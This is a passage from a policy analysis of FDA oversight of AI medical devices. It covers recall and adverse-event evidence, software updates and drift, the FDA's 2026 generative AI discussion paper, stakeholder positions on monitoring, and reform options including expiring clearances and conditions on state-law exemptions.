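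In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) studied devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 through 2018. They used software to extract the predicates from the public files. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled themselves, according to MedTech Dive. Devices with several predicates also had more recalls. Devices with older predicates had fewer, which doesn't fit the view that an old predicate is a weak basis for clearance.

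Everhart's team did not want to abolish the 510(k) route. One member, Pinar Karaca-Mandic, said in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that it "energizes innovation and competition" and that the FDA could add guidance on the riskier device characteristics.

Neither study shows that a bad predicate causes a bad device. Some kinds of device are more dangerous than others, and a new device usually has a predicate of the same kind. A maker may also have a good reason to cite a recalled device when it is submitting a corrected version of its own product. Makers of AI programs often cite their own earlier version as the predicate for an update.

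RAPS (2023), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted a specialist named Henry, who objected that a Class I recall can result from a later change to a product that was safe when the FDA reviewed it. In that case, the recall doesn't show whether the device was a sound predicate at the time. Henry's point also makes recalls weaker evidence for or against the original review of an AI device, because the version that failed may not be the version the FDA reviewed.

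### What adverse-event reports leave out

The FDA's adverse-event database, MAUDE, collects mandatory reports from makers, importers and hospitals, and voluntary reports from anyone else. Makers must report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

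Most AI devices have no adverse-event reports. Lin and colleagues audited 691 devices and found 489 reports for 36 of them, covering 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 to a set of 823 cleared devices. Those reports covered 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths.

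Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory instrument from bioMérieux that identifies microbes, and most of its 319 reports concern wrong identifications. The other is a blood glucose meter from DarioHealth that works with a phone app. Most of the AI devices are for radiology, but few of these reports involve them, so the database offers little information about the programs that read scans.

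Babic and colleagues warn against using the totals to rank safety. The companies with the most reports may just be the most diligent. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people used each product, so the reports cannot be converted into rates. Some of the glucose meter reports describe user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform that sends heart-monitor alarms to doctors had only two reports, but in both cases the emergency alert failed to reach the right person, which could kill someone if it happened again.

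The categories can also mislead. In both reports that list a death, the family had told DarioHealth of the death without blaming the meter. One caller later made clear that the death was unrelated, and in the other case there was no sign that the device was involved. In an injury report about HeartFlow, which analyzes heart scans, a patient received a negative result but later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow concluded that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake, so Babic's team considers "injury" the wrong label. That judgment suits a researcher studying the algorithm, but a hospital that wants to know how often the service gives false reassurance should count the case.

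Many reports are incomplete, more often for AI devices than for others:

| Information | Missing for AI devices | Missing for medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Without the location, nobody can use the database to check whether the reports come mostly from sites with a particular scanner or patient population.

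The deepest problem is that each report describes one patient, and better forms would not solve it. Babic's team gives the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. The program may still be working properly, because about one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 such patients had the disease, the program's estimates would be badly wrong, but no one could tell from a single case.

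The bleed detector has the same problem. When the FDA cleared it, it would have missed 100 of 1,000 bleeds. After the scanners changed, it missed 160. A doctor who reports one missed bleed cannot tell whether it is one of the 100 expected misses or one of the 60 added by drift. If the maker received all 160 reports and knew there had been 1,000 bleeds, it could work out that performance had fallen. But few doctors would report a miss by a program whose label already warns that it misses some bleeds.

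Babic's team names three problems that the adverse-event form cannot record. Two are kinds of drift, in which either the mix of patients changes or the relationship between their characteristics and the disease does. The third is instability, in which a program gives very different answers for two similar patients. A reporter can notice this only by comparing the patients. Programs that are merely useless also go unreported, because doctors may just ignore unhelpful alarms and have no reason to tell the FDA.

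### What a count of recalls measures

A recall happens only if someone notices an error and tells the maker, and the maker then investigates, concludes that the device violates the law, and treats the correction as a recall. The number of recalls can therefore be low because devices rarely fail or because one of these steps rarely happens.

Errors by AI programs often go unnoticed. As the breast-screening studies showed, a rise in missed cancers is much harder to notice than a rise in false alarms. Recalls therefore probably overrepresent failures that people can see, such as a program that crashes or stops sending results. Diagnostic and measurement errors led to most of the recalls that Lee's team found, so some wrong results are noticed. But that category includes both programs that report a length wrongly every time, which a user can catch with a ruler, and programs that miss a few more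 tumors, which a user probably can't detect.

Recall counts can also make a careful maker look worse than a careless one. Suppose two companies sell bleed detectors with the same hidden fault. The first tests its program on recent scans every quarter, finds the fault and recalls the product, while the second never tests. The recall database shows one recall for the first company and none for the second, even though the second company's customers are still at risk.

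The same software patch can be a recall or an ordinary release, a problem that physical devices mostly do not have. If a maker discovers that its latest version misses small bleeds, it might announce a correction, and the FDA might record a recall. If the maker puts the same fix into the next scheduled version and describes it as an improvement, no recall appears. Lee's team acknowledges as a limitation that its study omits updates nobody labelled as recalls. Under the FDA's definition, whether a fix is a recall depends on whether the device broke the law, not on the maker's preference, but the maker makes that judgment first and outsiders see only the result.

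The FDA's recall classes are an imperfect guide to how much harm a device did. Dubin and colleagues compare two products the FDA cleared in the same year, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy and a surgical stapler. The hip recall was only Class II and the stapler recall was Class I, yet the hip did much more damage to public health. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth-control implant that had raised major safety concerns, without a formal recall. A recall also doesn't show how long a fault lasted. Of the 182 events in Lee's count, 108 were still open when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

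A recall is therefore better evidence of a problem than the absence of recalls is of safety. A recall means that someone found a problem and the maker accepted it, while a device with no recalls may be safe, or nobody may have looked for problems.

### Whether a fault was there at clearance or came with an update

None of the AI recall studies separates faults that were present when the FDA cleared a device from faults that an update introduced, which is the distinction that matters most for software that changes. Chen's codes come closest, but they identify the kind of mistake and not the version in which it first appeared.

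The timing of recalls might seem to offer a way around this. Let h(t) be the rate at which makers recall devices t months after clearance. It has two parts:

h(t) = f(t) + u(t)

Here f(t) is the rate from faults present from the start, and u(t) is the rate from faults that updates introduced. The rate f should start high and fall as makers find the original faults, while u should jump after each release. The falling yearly rate in Lee's data fits a large f, but it would also fit a large u if makers released most of their updates soon after clearance. The shape of h is also uncertain. In Ren's model, the risk for a typical device rises almost in proportion to time, from 0.3% at 30 days to 1.8% at 180 days and 3.7% at a year, which implies a nearly constant rate.

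The FDA's numbering makes the timing even harder to interpret. When a maker sends an update through a new 510(k), the new version gets its own number and clearance date. If the maker recalls that version four months later for a fault in the update, the records show an early recall of a new device. Some of the 43% of recalls that came within a year of clearance may be of this kind, because Wu and colleagues found that makers had gone back to the FDA with at least one update for about a quarter of AI devices.

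Under premarket approval, by contrast, a maker changes an approved device by filing a supplement to the original application, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original number, even if the change caused it. Dubin's team cites the recall of Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, as an example.

Supplements are public, so researchers can at least count the changes. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) followed 373 devices the FDA approved from 2008 through 2019 and the 10,776 supplements their makers filed. Makers recalled 97 of the devices. Each additional supplement a year was associated with a 28% higher rate of recall (hazard ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.44) and a 32% higher rate of Class I recall (1.32, 1.06 to 1.64).

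The study by Dubin and colleagues is the closest evidence that changes after authorization can bring problems, but its relevance to AI software is limited. About two-thirds of the supplements dealt with manufacturing, such as a new way to sterilize a part, and only 15% with design or components. A popular device may collect more supplements because its maker keeps improving it, and more recalls because more patients have it. A maker that learns of a fault may also file supplements to fix it, in which case the fault led to the changes. Dubin and colleagues say that their study cannot prove causation.

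It can be hard to trace a recall to an earlier change in the device. In 2010 the FDA approved a design change to the HeartMate II, a pump that helps a failing heart. The change affected the bend relief, a fitting at the pump's end. In 2012 a Class I recall followed because bend reliefs were coming loose. The recall record does not mention the earlier change. Dubin's team could connect the two only by comparing separate FDA entries with published research on the device, and most recalls have no such research.

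Researchers usually cannot check whether recalls of AI devices cluster after updates, because updates that makers release without a new 510(k) leave no public record. The makers have the version numbers, release dates and complaints needed for this comparison, but they do not have to publish them.

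## What makers, hospitals, patients and scholars propose

No one can tell from public records how often updates harm patients, so choosing rules depends partly on judgment. In August 2026 the FDA asked for outside views on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, such as the language model in UpDoc's diabetes app. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Comments are weaker evidence than tests or recall records because they come from people with a stake in the outcome, but they show what informed parties believe and want, and sometimes point to practical problems missing from the data.

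The FDA made the request in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy, and it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal authority. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

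### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales, one for how independently it acts and one for how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The least independent functions give information without steering the user, as a heart-risk score does. At the next level a function directs the user to do something, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone.

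Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports the agency's examples of how such software could rank. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care, or on how to adjust insulin, ranks high even though the software only gives information. A program that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that independently ordered clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its rating.

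The amount of evidence required would depend on these ratings. UpDoc's app tells patients how much insulin to take, yet its clearance file names an earlier insulin system as the predicate and lists no clinical studies. Under the two scales, reviewers would first consider the danger of a wrong dose, however closely the app resembled its predicate. But Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how the scales relate to device classes I, II and III, which largely determine a device's route to market.

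The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports using the two scales to decide how much evidence and monitoring a device needs. It opposes using them to choose a device's class or route, which it says the existing law on classification and equivalence should decide. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because makers could otherwise rate similar products differently. Finally, it asks for requirements to increase gradually, so that makers do not design products to fall just below a boundary.

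The FDA suggests that software for patients may need a higher harm rating because patients cannot check its output. The Chamber replies that the rating should depend on what happens between the output and the treatment. A tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. The two positions are compatible if a clinician checks the output before anyone acts on it.

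### Testing a device like a doctor

Nobody can test a chatbot on every question a patient might ask, so the FDA borrows from medical training, where examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and then watch the doctor at work. Under this "competency-based" approach, a maker would begin with benchmarks, which are large sets of test cases that do not involve treating patients. The benchmarks would test whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its purpose, expresses uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and performs equally well for different groups of patients.

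The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The least demanding option is to run the device on stored patient data. The next is shadow deployment, in which the device processes live cases but nobody sees its output. The maker could also use actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases or run a prospective study, though not every device would need a prospective study.

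For open-ended answers, the FDA suggests using a panel of qualified clinicians or a typical clinician as the standard, rather than a predicate device as in 510(k) review. The FDA would then judge whether the device is good enough for the task, and an old predicate with poor performance could no longer set the standard. However, the agency has not proposed to replace the equivalence test and could not do so without Congress, which wrote that test into law.

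The Chamber rejects the word "competency" because it implies general, human-like ability. It wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and a clear account of where the device fails. Those tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's benchmarks. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, also doubts that the new vocabulary adds much, since benchmarking and confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that makers already do.

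Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts are concerned about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and about possible "regulator confusion". The comparison with doctors also fails when a device is updated. A doctor's knowledge and habits change little in the month after an exam, but a company can replace a model overnight, leaving exam results that describe a model no longer in use.

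### Less proof before sale and more checking afterwards

The FDA also asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the maker monitors it more closely after sale. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance and had lobbied for this trade, argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It acknowledges that the trade would also help makers financially, because they could pay for much of the evidence once they have revenue.

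The argument for relying on data collected after a device reaches the market holds only if the monitoring happens. Lenz says the FDA has told makers of premarket approval and De Novo devices that later data can sometimes settle open questions, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Kim cites a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on the FDA's new monitoring system, which the FDA said had much less money than it needed. If the FDA relaxes review first and the monitoring never happens, patients will be less protected than they are now.

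The trade also fits 510(k) awkwardly, because a maker has to show equivalence before sale and can't just promise to show it later. The FDA might therefore need a change in the law before it could use the trade for most AI devices.

The agency names three ways to monitor a device: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for drift. These methods catch different problems. If a language-model company changes the model behind a medical device without telling the maker, a nightly benchmark, which Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024, could reveal the change by morning. But if the hospital's patients change and the model does not, its benchmark score will stay the same while it does worse in the clinic, and only recent cases can reveal the decline.

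Changes made by another company are a particular concern because many generative AI devices rely on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that the device maker licenses. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for testing the finished product. It asks whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect changes, and suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would describe the model and promise to announce updates. It acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A device maker that accounts for few of the developer's sales may also be unable to insist on advance notice, so freezing the model version, where the developer allows it, may protect patients better than relying on notice.

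### Who should monitor a model and who should pay

The fullest public arguments about monitoring come from an earlier consultation. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, with comments due by December 1, according to Mondaq (2025). The table summarizes the main replies that MedTech Dive reported.

| Group | What it wants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AdvaMed, device makers | Existing quality rules, applied according to risk | New rules would duplicate controls that already work |
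| Medical Device Manufacturers Association | Special monitoring only in special cases, such as models that learn continuously | Locked models may carry less risk |
| American Hospital Association | Monitoring by makers, from periodic retesting to constant surveillance, according to risk | Hospitals cannot see inside the models, and some lack staff |
| American College of Surgeons | Monitoring by vendors | Surgeons should not have to do it |
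| Light Collective, a patient group | Measures that include extra visits, delays and distress | Ordinary performance figures miss these burdens |

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that hospital and doctor groups want makers to answer for safety and performance because, they say, makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, also asked for maker accountability and wider use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs).

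Radiologists, who use most AI devices, had earlier disagreed with makers over whether the current rules are adequate. After an FDA meeting in November 2024, the American College of Radiology said the agency needed to update its routes to market for generative AI, while AdvaMed, which represents makers, said the agency's existing powers were enough (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

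Makers and hospitals agree on more than their lobbying suggests. Both want the strictest checks on the riskiest devices, and neither argues that hospitals should carry the main burden. They disagree about whether the FDA should require monitoring or leave it to each maker's quality system.

The evidence does not support a general exemption from monitoring for locked models. Mia, the breast-screening AI in Scotland, did not change, but a software upgrade to the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women it would have recalled. A monitoring rule that covered only continuously learning models would have missed this case and would apply to few if any devices now on the market.

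None of the groups in MedTech Dive's account explains how to fund monitoring. If makers must do it, they will probably add the cost to the price of the software, so hospitals will still pay. But the cost should be lower than if each hospital monitored on its own, because a maker can combine cases from many hospitals. Suppose a hospital sees 100 confirmed bleeds a year. It would need about 220, or more than two years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the bleed detector's sensitivity from 90% to 84%. With 20 such hospitals, the maker would have enough data in six weeks.

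Combining the data can hide a fall in sensitivity at a single hospital. If the fall occurred at only one of the 20 hospitals, overall sensitivity would drop by just 0.3 points, and the maker would have to break down the results by scanner or site to find it. Hospitals would still have to confirm diagnoses and send them to the maker, which takes staff time that small hospitals may not have. Under a workable division of labor, the maker would be responsible for the analysis and hospitals would be paid for the data.

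Patients asked for information as well as monitoring. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, told the FDA that patients should know how AI affects their care and when a model changes. MedTech Dive reported that at the agency's November 2024 meeting, patient advocate Grace Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to know if AI was used in decisions about them. A maker's quality system does not meet this request, however good it is, because its records stay inside the company.

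### Clearance that expires

Lee, Dai and colleagues, who counted early recalls of AI devices, favor a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies new evidence. The best argument for this is that it would require a new review of both updated models and old ones whose performance has drifted, even if no one had noticed a change.

The main objection to making clearances expire is the workload. If each clearance lasted three years, the 1,614 entries on the FDA's AI list would bring about 540 renewals a year, compared with 335 new authorizations in 2025. The number would be lower because some listed products have left the market. Small makers might also withdraw useful programs because they could not afford the tests, and hospitals would then lose those programs on a fixed date even if nothing was wrong with them.

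A narrower rule could apply only to devices that reached the market without a clinical study, or let makers renew clearance with the monitoring data they already collect. The renewal would have to use data from recent patients, because a locked model would pass a repeat of its original test every time.

Whether a maker kept its state exemption after a clearance expired would depend on the wording of the state's law. Colorado's 2024 act exempted systems that a federal agency had "cleared", so a maker whose clearance had lapsed would have struggled to claim the exemption. The 2026 act exempts any device "subject to oversight". A device remains subject to oversight after its clearance expires, so its maker could lose permission to sell it and still be exempt from the state law.

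### Kim's three proposals

Kim, who objects to comparing AI models with older programs, offers three remedies. The most modest would amend the equivalence test so that an AI device can claim a predicate only if it matches or beats the predicate's performance on recent data that the maker did not use in training. Kim has good grounds for requiring outside data, citing a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 radiology algorithms did worse on such data than in their makers' own tests.

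This proposal would be hard to apply to many current predicates. A maker cannot run a heart program and a breast program on the same patients, so a device like EchoGo Pro would probably have to go through De Novo instead, which may be a benefit. Even when two programs do the same job, the maker would need access to a competitor's software.

Kim also wants the result to be statistically significant. If that means proving the device is no worse at all, a device exactly as good as its predicate would pass only 2.5% of the time under the usual test. Congress would therefore have to allow a margin, and small losses could then add up from one device to the next. The requirement would also apply only when a maker files a 510(k), so it would not cover updates that makers release on their own judgment.

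Kim's second remedy is to regulate medical AI as drugs. Doctors often cannot explain how a drug works from its chemistry, so regulators rely on trials, and Kim argues that models with millions of parameters should be tested the same way. Software trials could be cheaper, because makers could test many models on shared collections of patient data. But unless the FDA kept the cases secret and replaced them regularly, makers would gradually tune their models to them, as the simulations of reused test data showed.

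Kim concedes that regulating AI as a drug is an imperfect fit. The FDA's drug center would need to build expertise in AI, and most products would combine a "drug" with ordinary software that another center regulates. Each new version of a model might need its own application. Kim calls that arguably the right way to ensure safety, but it could delay a fix to the bleed detector while the worse version stays in use.

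The third remedy is a new FDA center for medical AI, which could set standards, hold test data and adapt as AI takes over more of what doctors do. Kim admits that this is unlikely to be a priority after the FDA's staff cuts in 2025. A new center would make little difference to updates if it still applied the equivalence test.

Either of the last two reforms could unintentionally remove AI models from state exemptions. Colorado's exemption covers a "medical device". If Congress reclassified AI models as drugs or as a new kind of product, the exemption would no longer cover them unless the state amended it. Their makers could then owe update notices just as federal review became stricter.

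### Separate rules for academic medical centers

Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should create a framework for AI models that academic medical centers both develop and use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks the government should neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and three experts who spoke to RAPS support him.

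The case is strongest for models used only in the hospital that built them. Its staff can compare a model's results with their own patients' diagnoses, and can retrain it for local scanners without the drop in performance at other hospitals that the collapsed-lung experiment found. The Mayo Clinic, for example, already monitors 17 radiology algorithms of its own.

The main objection is that the same institution would build the model, judge it and benefit from it. Hospitals also merge, share software and start companies, so a model built for one hospital may spread to others. Congress would need to define when a model that spreads this way becomes a commercial device, and to require someone outside the development team to check the results.

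State exemptions would matter less for these models than for commercial products. If Congress stopped classifying them as devices, they would lose Colorado's device exemption, but the hospitals would keep their separate HIPAA exemption. A Denver teaching hospital would therefore have few obligations under the state act either way, so the conditions in the federal framework would matter more.

### Looser rules for changing software

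Brian Miller, a hospital physician and former FDA official who teaches at Johns Hopkins University, leads a research group on market-driven approaches to FDA regulation. In KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026), he discusses what happens when the FDA applies its 1976 device framework to a technology that learns and changes. One market-driven option would be to loosen review before sale and let buyers judge how well each version works.

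The best argument for looser review is that treating every improvement as a hazard delays good updates, which can harm patients as surely as letting bad ones through. While the bleed detector's maker waited for clearance, the old version missed 40 more of every 1,000 bleeds than the retrained one would have. Makers that expect a long review may also save up fixes instead of releasing them when they are ready.

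The main objection to looser review is that hospitals can stop buying a bad product only if they can recognize one, and missed disease is hard to notice. Looser review would therefore work better if makers had to publish results for each version, so that buyers could compare them.

The FDA tried something similar in its precertification pilot, choosing nine companies with good records on quality and safety and offering their software a faster route to market. According to Kim, some senators said the pilot exceeded the agency's authority, and the FDA conceded at the end that it needed new powers. In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt radiology software from review because of a similar doubt about whether a company's record is a reliable guide to its next product.

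A more cautious proposal is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies use a product under relaxed rules for a limited time and share the results. ATA Action wants the federal government and the states to run sandboxes together. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House also told the FDA to help create them, and it expects participants to commit to sharing data openly.

States that exempt devices because the FDA checks them would have less reason to do so if federal rules were loosened. Colorado's current clause would still exempt those devices, because a lightly regulated device is still subject to oversight. A joint sandbox could handle this better by suspending state duties only while the company reports its results.

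### Conditions a state could attach

A state could instead write the condition into the exemption. It could exempt a device only while the FDA's review covers the version in use, through either a clearance or an authorized PCCP, or only while monitoring shows that the device meets a fixed standard. The table applies both versions to the bleed detector, assuming a standard of 87% sensitivity and enough cases to measure sensitivity accurately.

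| Version in use | Colorado's 2026 clause | Exempt while FDA review covers the version | Exempt while monitoring shows at least 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared version, still at 90% | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Cleared version, down to 84% through drift | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Retrained under a PCCP, at 88% | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Retrained and released on the maker's own judgment, at 88% | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |

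Monitoring is the better test of safety, because it detects the drifted version and passes the good update. But the duties in Colorado's act cover updates, not drift, so the maker of the drifted detector could lose its exemption and still not have to tell hospitals that sensitivity had fallen to 84%. A state that made monitoring a condition of exemption would also have to require makers to disclose the results, and would need someone able to check them.

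A condition based on FDA review fits Colorado's existing duties much better. A state notice would add the most when a maker releases an update on its own judgment, because the FDA does not review the new version or advise the maker to tell users. For an update under a PCCP, the state could reasonably accept the user notice that the FDA already recommends.

This condition might lead a maker to delay a small improvement to keep its exemption, or to file unnecessary submissions with the FDA. The state could limit this by removing only the exemption from update notices, so that a maker that released a version on its own would have to send hospitals a short message but not take on the whole set of duties. Makers would also need to record which clearance or plan covers each version, because the public files do not show it.

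How a state writes its law can also affect whether federal law preempts it. If a state required device makers specifically to monitor their models, a maker could argue that the state had added to the federal requirements. Narrowing an exemption in a general AI law would probably be safer, because federal device law usually leaves general laws in place.

In Colorado, changing only the device clause would do little for hospitals, because a maker that handles patient data as a hospital's business associate is exempt under the separate HIPAA clause, whatever version of its device it has released. To make sure that hospitals hear about updates, the legislature would have to attach the same condition to both exemptions.
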